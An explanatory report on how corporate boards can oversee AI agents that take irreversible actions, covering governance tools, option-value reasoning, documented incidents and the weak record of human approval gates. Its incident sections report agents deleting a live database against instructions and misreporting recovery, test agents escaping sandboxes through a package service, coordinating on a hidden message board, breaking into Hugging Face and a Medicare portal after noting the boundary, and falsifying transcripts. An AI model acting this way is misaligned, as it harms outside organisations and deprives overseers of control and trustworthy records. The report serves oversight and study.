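# Corporate board oversight of AI systems that can take irreversible high-stakes actions

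## What boards do and what makes an action irreversible

A company's board of directors is a group of mostly part-time members who appoint and supervise its executives and are legally accountable for the company. Boards now also have to supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as deleting files, paying invoices or changing the settings of a live service. Some of these actions cannot be undone. Board oversight of such systems means deciding which actions an agent may take and under what conditions, then checking that those conditions are met. This applies to companies that use AI agents as well as those that build them. People disagree about whether directors have the knowledge and means to do it.

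### Directors, committees and management

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* provides that a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to leave the daily running of the company to executives, known collectively as management, and at large companies they do. The board keeps the bigger decisions. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2025), a non-binding international standard that governments last revised in 2023, these include strategy, annual budgets, large acquisitions, the choice of chief executive and the amount of risk the company will take. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's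 own guide. Some countries split the work between a supervisory board and a management board of executives, and the OECD intends its principles to apply to both single-board and two-board systems.

Boards are small and meet infrequently. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025) found that most American public companies have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees. Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits directors, reviewed filings from 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The average board had 10.7 members, 9.2 of them independent, meaning roughly that they had no job at the company and no significant business tie to it. Boards met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and the median was six.

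Directors read a good deal between meetings, but their total time commitment is still modest, at about eight working weeks a year. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) found in its 2025 survey that an independent director's yearly commitment had grown from under 250 hours to over 300 in ten years. A separate Spencer Stuart survey put the average at 321 hours for public companies, including travel. Only 95 directors answered that question, but the result is close to NACD's.

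A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject for the board, such as audit, pay or risk. Delaware law lets a committee exercise most of the board's powers, and committees can examine a subject in more depth than a full board meeting allows. Audit committees in the S&P 500 meet 8.1 times a year on average. The OECD holds that the full board stays responsible for what its committees decide. It also sees value in separating risk from audit, partly because audit committees already have too much to do.

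Directors depend on other people for nearly everything they know about the company. The Delaware Code protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. Without that protection, few people would accept a job that takes 300 hours a year and makes them responsible for a whole company. The drawback of relying on these reports is that a board sees mostly what management shows it.

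### Five tools of oversight

Directors therefore supervise at a distance, using five main tools: risk limits, delegated authority, reporting, escalation and audit. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices.

A risk limit is the amount and kind of loss a company will accept in pursuit of its aims. "Low appetite for payment errors" is a loose limit because staff cannot measure anything against it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter form for companies that train the most capable AI models. The company first sets a tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. It then pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable signs that its safeguards work. Once a danger sign passes its threshold, the paired safeguard sign must reach a threshold of its own. For the invoice agent, the tolerance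 might be a chance below 1% a year of losing more than $1 million. The danger sign could be the most the agent can pay out in a day, and the safeguard sign could be the share of planted false invoices that the company's checks catch.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should, in principle, set the risk tolerance when society bears the harm. The Federal Aviation Administration does this, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance.

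A company's delegations of authority set out who may decide what. A board might let the chief executive commit $10 million without asking, and the chief executive might let a junior accountant approve $5,000. An AI agent needs its own limits too. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Australian directors, advises boards to agree on "bright lines" that no agent may cross alone, such as making an irreversible or high-value transaction above a set threshold. The guide also notes that an agent with authority to book travel may have technical access that lets it approve expenses or reassign budgets. A human clerk who discovered this access would probably know not to use it, but an agent's limits have to be built into the software as well as written into the policy.

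Reporting is the regular flow of information from management to the board. In this case, it covers the number of payments, the errors and the money that nobody could recover. Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and monitor it, which is the core of their duty of oversight.

Escalation means passing a problem up from staff to executives to the board when it happens, under set rules and within a set time, instead of waiting for a scheduled report. For example, staff might have to report any wrong payment over $100,000 to the finance chief within an hour and to the head of the audit committee within a day. The Delaware Code doesn't make directors wait for their next scheduled meeting. They can meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. The OECD also wants employees to have a confidential contact point for reporting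 illegal or unethical conduct, which is useful when the person who should pass a problem up also caused it.

Auditors check whether the other four tools work. Internal auditors are the company's own staff, and the OECD considers it good practice for them to report to an independent audit committee, so that they don't answer only to the managers whose work they examine. External auditors come from an outside firm and usually examine the financial statements, so a board that wants an outsider to test an agent's permissions will generally have to ask for that separately. Auditors could test the invoice agent by sending it a false invoice and seeing whether it pays.

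### AI agents and irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Evans and colleagues contrast agents with the AI systems that most organisations use, which respond to a prompt and then stop. A chatbot can draft a letter that promises a refund, but a person still has to send it. An agent can send the letter and pay the refund, and it may start more agents to handle the next hundred customers.

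An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would cost nearly as much as the harm. The obstacle is sometimes technical. If an agent deletes a customer database that has no backup, the data are gone. With a backup from the previous night, the company loses a day's entries and some hours of work.

Legal and financial obstacles can prevent a company from reversing an action even when its software works properly. Once a payment has settled, the money belongs to the recipient. The company can correct its ledger, but it gets the money back only if the recipient agrees or a court orders it.

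Effects on outsiders are the hardest to reverse. A competitor who has read a trade secret still knows it after the sender deletes the message, and a person injured by a machine stays injured. An action can also be only partly reversible. For example, a hospital can restore a deleted appointment list, but that doesn't help a patient who missed treatment in the meantime.

Whether an action can be reversed depends only partly on its type. It also depends heavily on arrangements that management controls, such as whether the company keeps backups or holds large payments for a day before releasing them, so companies can, at some expense, make their actions somewhat more reversible.

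Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. This is an uncertain estimate of how common irreversible actions are, because Claude classified the calls, the sample covers one provider, and the researchers could not always tell a real action from a test. The figure also doesn't measure danger. The researchers' example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails are harmless. A board's concern is the smaller set of actions that are both irreversible and harmful when wrong.

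### Why irreversibility changes a decision

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a decision-maker should treat irreversible choices whose consequences are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it, before learning the future benefits of either choice. Developing the land now rules out preserving it later, but preserving it now leaves both options open. This flexibility has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

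The same reasoning applies to any single action. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong. It gains 10 if it is right and loses 8 if it is wrong, and waiting long enough to find out loses 1.

| Choice | Result if right | Result if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo | +10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait, then act only if right | +9 | −1 | 4 |
| Act now, and undo if wrong at a total loss of 1 | +10 | −1 | 4.5 |

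Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 4 because it avoids the loss of 8 in half the cases. If the company can undo the action at a total loss of 1, acting at once is worth 4.5, slightly more than waiting. The result changes only because the loss from reversing the action is smaller, since the odds and the possible gain are the same in both cases.

In Fisher's terms, the option value is E[max(act, refrain)] − max(E[act], E[refrain]), where E is the average over the possible cases. The first term is the average result of learning the truth and then picking the better course, here half of 10, or 5. The second is the best average result of picking one course in ignorance, here 1. The difference, here 4, can never be negative. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates this value of learning from the net value of holding back,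 which the investment literature also calls option value. In the example, the net value is 3, the gap between waiting and acting now.

If pausing an AI agent would reveal whether its planned action is a mistake, and the only cost is the delay, pausing is better than acting only when the chance of error, multiplied by the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo the action, exceeds the cost of the delay. For an action that goes wrong once in a thousand times, that loss must be more than a thousand times the cost of the delay. Most of an agent's actions will not meet this test, so a company that paused its agents before every step would waste money.

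The other consequence, which Fisher stresses, is that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. In the example, waiting without learning anything is worth 0, less than acting blindly. An approval gate, where an agent must stop until a person permits the next action, is therefore worth using only when that person learns something before answering.

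The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. If the 8 covers only the company's own loss, not those of customers or strangers, the company will wait less often than it should.

### The pace of agents and the pace of boards

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 1% are irreversible, close to the share in Anthropic's sample. Suppose also that 0.1% of those irreversible actions are wrong, a rate assumed purely for illustration. The agents then take 1,000 irreversible actions a day and get one of them wrong. About 90 such errors would accumulate between quarterly board meetings, or about 60 if the board meets six times a year, the median in the S&P 500.

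An error rate ten times lower would produce nine errors a quarter, and one ten times higher would produce 900. Evans and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes can spread quickly before anyone detects them, so a quarter's worth might come in a single afternoon rather than at a steady rate of one a day.

Directors could not review each of these irreversible actions. One minute on each would take 1,500 hours a quarter, while nine independent directors working 321 hours a year each have about 720 hours a quarter for all the company's business. The review would also come too late, because by the time the board meets, the payment has settled or the secret has been disclosed.

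Management faces a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and it argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the number of approvals required also supports it.

A board can set limits beforehand and check that they hold. It can decide which irreversible actions no agent may take alone and how large a loss the company will tolerate. It can require management to build those limits into the software, for instance through circuit breakers, which automatically halt a system when it passes a set limit. Afterwards it can ask how many irreversible actions the agents took, how many were wrong and whether any exceeded a limit, and it can send auditors to check the answers. Directors can do this without reading logs,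 but they need managers who have already worked out which of the agents' actions are irreversible.

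## Incidents in which AI agents took damaging or unauthorised actions

AI agents have deleted data against instructions and broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. The best-documented intrusions come from training or testing by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Agents in those settings often run with fewer safeguards than the ones customers use, so these cases are a poor guide to how often ordinary companies will have similar incidents. They are better evidence of how far an agent can get before anyone stops it and how long people with authority can take to find out.

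### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs software on request. Lemkin reported publicly that the agent had deleted the application's live database after he told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent's messages also stated that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

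Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Until then, Lemkin's instruction had existed only in a conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from disobeying it. The news spread quickly because Lemkin was watching and complained in public.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

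In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to choose safeguards for it. This test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents ran without some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability.

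According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, and one of them copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

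Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, and the agents' attempted change to its source code never reached a live product. The copying is harder to reverse, because once private code has left a company or private data has appeared in public, nobody can be sure they have found every copy.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they improvised a message board inside an internal service that OpenAI provided for downloading software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

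The agents had little to gain from the attack. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the test's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

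Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond their task, then carried on. A company therefore can't count on an agent to stop at a boundary just because the agent can describe it.

The sandboxes blocked direct access to the internet, but the package service could reach the internet, and the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but these tests ran without them.

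### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
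| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the test and, on 20 July, connected its agents with Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Responders had by then identified the message board, the channel agents would later use to coordinate the attack, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it. The repair wiped the message board, and agents built a new one on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

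This was a failure to escalate. On-call staff made the decision of 27 June about what must have seemed a technical oddity in a test. Stopping the run would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, whereas much of the loss from continuing fell on another company. A rule can correct for that imbalance. For example, if an agent is found outside its permitted network, the test might have to stop until a named executive has reviewed it.

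Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether its own data were safe. It discovered its part in the attack through an alert on 19 July, triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI, where they had gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

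Shutting the agents down took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found running. It also delayed some of its largest training runs. A board that asks for an emergency stop should also ask whether management has a complete list of what it would need to stop.

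Wijk and colleagues spent six days working on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of the work, which excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The account of which employees saw which warning, the part most relevant to directors, therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

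Evaluators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, making it look as though the agents had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but an auditor reviewing an agent's work needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI looked for similar behaviour in the records of its earlier training and testing. It found that on 18 June an agent researching medical spending had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

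*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI, reporting on its own agent, said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. The government can delete the test file and repair the flaw, but it cannot undo the disclosure, even if the data were not very sensitive.

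OpenAI's security team had recorded the case internally by 12 August, 55 days after the access. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. S&P 500 boards meet about every 51 days on average, so even a board that held only regular meetings would probably have met between the access and the email.

The government was partly responsible for how slowly news of the breach travelled. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites Guardian reporting that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

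Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he also said staff were treating the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An agent's entry into a foreign government's systems is also a legal and diplomatic matter, so security engineers should not be the only people judging it.

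It is unclear how far news of the breach had risen within OpenAI by early September. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known, or he may have chosen to wait for the formal notice.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and will notify affected organisations before it fully understands a case. The company reported a later intrusion to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Although this is only one case, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, it suggests that much of the earlier delay came from choices about when to tell people.

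### Cases at other developers

Anthropic's agents have broken into other organisations' websites too, according to Information Age. METR says Anthropic has reported cases of agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's did, according to The Decoder.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusion into an Australian government website. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents reached data on at least five Australian federal and state government sites. The two companies' reviews may have differed in method and coverage, so the results don't show which company is safer.

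The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Most of the other cases are difficult to check because few outsiders have had the kind of access that Wijk and colleagues had.

### When directors learned of the incidents

OpenAI's technical report describes teams from across the company reporting regularly to "executive leadership" during the response to the Hugging Face attack. The date they told the board of directors does not appear to be public. The same is true of the Medicare case.

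On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the attack with oversight from its board-level Safety and Security Committee. At least some directors must therefore have known about the attack within four days of OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved, which is fast for a board that meets a few times a year. The statement does not show whether anyone had told them about the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 5 July, when the information could still have helped to prevent the attack.

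The same gap makes it hard to judge the directors. If management told them about the early warnings, they can be judged on how they responded. Otherwise, the fault may lie in the reporting rules they had approved.

### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

Incidents are a selection of the worst cases, but Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents gives a rough picture of normal use. The study estimated that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. Claude also estimated from the context of each call how closely people were supervising it. Anthropic found that 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

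The real level of supervision is probably lower than the measured level, because when the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. However, some companies may review an agent's output at a later stage that Anthropic can't see, which would make the real level higher.

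These averages also do not show whether people supervised the irreversible calls in particular. If those calls resembled the rest, nobody was involved in about 2,200 of the 8,000. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex ones.

Irreversible actions can look rarer when measured as a share of an agent's calls than as a share of its jobs. An agent may make a hundred calls to finish one job, mostly to read files or look something up. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they fell at random, about 55% of hundred-call jobs would contain at least one. Such calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the 55% figure. A company needs to count by job as well as by call to know how often its agents do something it cannot undo.

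People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, with users stepping in when needed. Stepping in works well when the agent is editing code, because the user can restore the previous version, but it is much less useful for a payment or an email, which the user has to stop before it is sent.

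In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. A destructive command can be a small detail in carrying out a sensible plan.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's larger sample, from late 2025 and early 2026. The riskier groups of actions involved security, financial transactions and medical information, although many of these actions may have been tests. The share of irreversible actions could well rise as companies give agents more work in finance or customer service.

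### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports give the number of failures but rarely the number of opportunities for failure. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would give a tiny rate that means very little, because one run can affect several organisations, hundreds of agents can attack a single one, and a search finds only the behaviour it can detect. The review was also unfinished. In October OpenAI was still spending more than $500,000 a day on it, and it reached back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* and Information Age.

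Many cases probably never become public. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after Reuters reported that they had taken over a German wiki (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). A company that never searches its records may look safer than one that does, because it will have nothing to report.

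Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation obliged OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, but the public may never see those reports.

Even a published report is limited by what its authors could say. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who state that they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

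Harms that a safeguard prevented are the least visible. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted file in the package service with one they controlled. If another system had loaded the file, the agents could have run their own commands on that system, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Outsiders know of this near miss only because investigators found it while examining a much larger failure.

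METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A board could ask management for a similar log without waiting for a regulator. The log would need to include attempts that safeguards blocked and the total number of actions the agents took, so that directors could tell whether a quarter with few incidents reflected better controls or less use.

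## Controls on irreversible actions and how well they work

A board can require management to restrict what AI agents do and to show that the restrictions work. Advisers most often recommend human approval. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observed that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Experiments and surveys suggest that people approve many bad requests, so a board also needs to know what other controls can do.

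### Registers of agents

A register lists every agent the company runs. Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox*, an article for directors, recommends recording each agent's owner, abilities and level of risk. The owner is a named person responsible for the agent's purpose and limits. A register prevents nothing by itself, but the company needs one to know where to apply the other controls and whom to call when an agent malfunctions.

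Registers miss agents that staff build without telling anyone. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, Sharma considers these agents a bigger risk than the ones a company buys and urges boards to order a search for them. Internal auditors can do this by listing the credentials that software uses to log in to the company's systems and comparing them with the register. If they find 140 agents and the register has 120, the board should ask who owns the other 20.

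Corporate Board Member also advises giving each agent its own credentials. If several agents share a login, the records don't show which of them acted, and staff can't disable one without disabling them all.

### Permissions that exclude destructive actions

Permissions set what an agent's account can do in other software. If the account of the invoice agent described earlier cannot delete records or change a supplier's bank details, the agent will not do either, even if it misunderstands an instruction. Permissions did not enforce Jason Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent.

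The usual advice is to give each agent only the permissions its job requires. Corporate Board Member also advises against giving agents direct access to live databases. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and only 53% said they restricted their agents' access.

Permissions tend to grow because staff add them for a project and forget to remove them. They can also be broader than they look, since an agent with permission to run scripts can do whatever those scripts do. A flaw in the software that enforces permissions can make them worthless, as happened with OpenAI's package service.

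Auditors can test whether permissions work by using the agent's own account to try to delete a dummy record, then reporting whether the system refused. A written policy is poor evidence that permissions work. The board can also ask how many permissions the agents hold but have not used for three months.

### Approval gates and automation bias

An approval gate can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated if the person who must approve the action notices them. Psychologists began studying whether people notice such mistakes long before AI agents existed, mostly in aviation. They call the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice "automation bias".

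In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. All the students knew that their gauges were completely accurate, and those with the computer also knew that it was highly reliable but fallible.

According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The flights included 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The computer failed to announce six of them. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Students followed these recommendations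 3.92 times on average (65%), and only one student followed none of them.

The students guessed that the computer was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, yet they still failed to check it. Over all 100 events, the group with the computer did somewhat better than the group without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The computer helped on average but led to worse results in the rare cases when it was wrong, which are the cases an approval gate exists to catch.

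A related test used pilots, who may be more careful than students pressing buttons for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning in a simulator. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

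To find out why people follow wrong advice, Skitka also gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to turn off, and told them how reliable each was. The students could plainly see both sources, and they generally chose the more reliable one. This suggests that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't look at the contrary evidence, so an approval screen should show it to them. For an invoice, the screen could put the supplier's previous bank details beside the new ones.

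### Recent evidence on people supervising agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell when an agent had given a wrong answer. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays a record of its steps. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard display and four with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Half of the answers were wrong.

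Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with the new one, taking nearly four minutes per task. These averages overstate how well they caught errors, because they accepted most of the correct answers. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The sample is tiny, and the participants were checking answers to questions rather than approving payments. Still, they were familiar with agents, could freely use a browser and knew they were meant to look for mistakes.

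*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports more favourable results for supervision. It tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight more. The supervised agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. Operator's own caution may explain part of this result, since the researchers chose the most cautious of the agents they tried.

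The participants watched recordings, and letting a recording play on counted as approval. They almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm a step such as an order. Between those requests, they mostly accepted what it did unless something surprised them. They noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, because they looked only at the items the agent had picked. People may therefore check an agent more carefully if it makes a few well-placed requests for confirmation than if they are only told to keep watch.

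In ordinary work, people often approve agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. These developers apparently did not take the same care with commands and file access, which can do damage that never shows up in the code.

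Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than their peers for six of the seven types of action. These findings come from paid volunteers' answers rather than records of behaviour, and they can't establish causation.

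Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code skip step-by-step approval about twice as often as newcomers. It notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may simply be adjusting the product to their preferences, though those preferences may themselves come from seeing too many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with users' review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, it might show a one-line command to run a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

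### Green's review of oversight policies

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments and found two flaws. People cannot reliably do the checking the policies require, and the requirement then lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms. This creates a false sense of security, and vendors and agencies can escape blame because a person signed off on each decision.

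Green wants to replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. His policies are for government algorithms, and companies have no equivalent of the public review. But a board could adopt the first stage almost unchanged by refusing to count a human approver as a safeguard until management has measured how many errors the approver catches.

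### How a board can tell whether approval works

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes several metrics, including how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex.

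These measures are indirect, because a low rejection rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. To test reviewers directly, both papers recommend planting wrong requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, with a safeguard that prevents any planted request from taking effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that a reviewer who misses a planted request take a break, change tasks or retrain.

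Directors should ask how many errors the company planted to test its reviewers. If it planted 20 and the reviewers caught them all, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because someone who misses 14% of errors has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching 20 in a row. It takes about 300 catches without a miss to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

### Two-person approval

Many companies already require two signatures on a large payment. If each signer independently misses 10% of bad requests, only 1% will get past both. The miss rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study was much higher, with 11 of 24 wrong answers accepted. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both accept about one in five wrong answers.

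The reviewers may not be independent, since each can assume that the other has checked. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, using much the same flight task. The pairs did not miss significantly fewer events or follow significantly fewer wrong recommendations. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation made no significant difference either. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed.

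The second students in the pairs shared a screen with the first and had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment is a weak test of a control that requires two people to each press a button. It does suggest that the second approver should work from the original documents without seeing the first approver's decision. The board can then ask how often the second person rejects a request that the first approved. If that never happens in a year of thousands of payments, the second review may be adding nothing to the first.

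### Approving ten requests instead of a thousand

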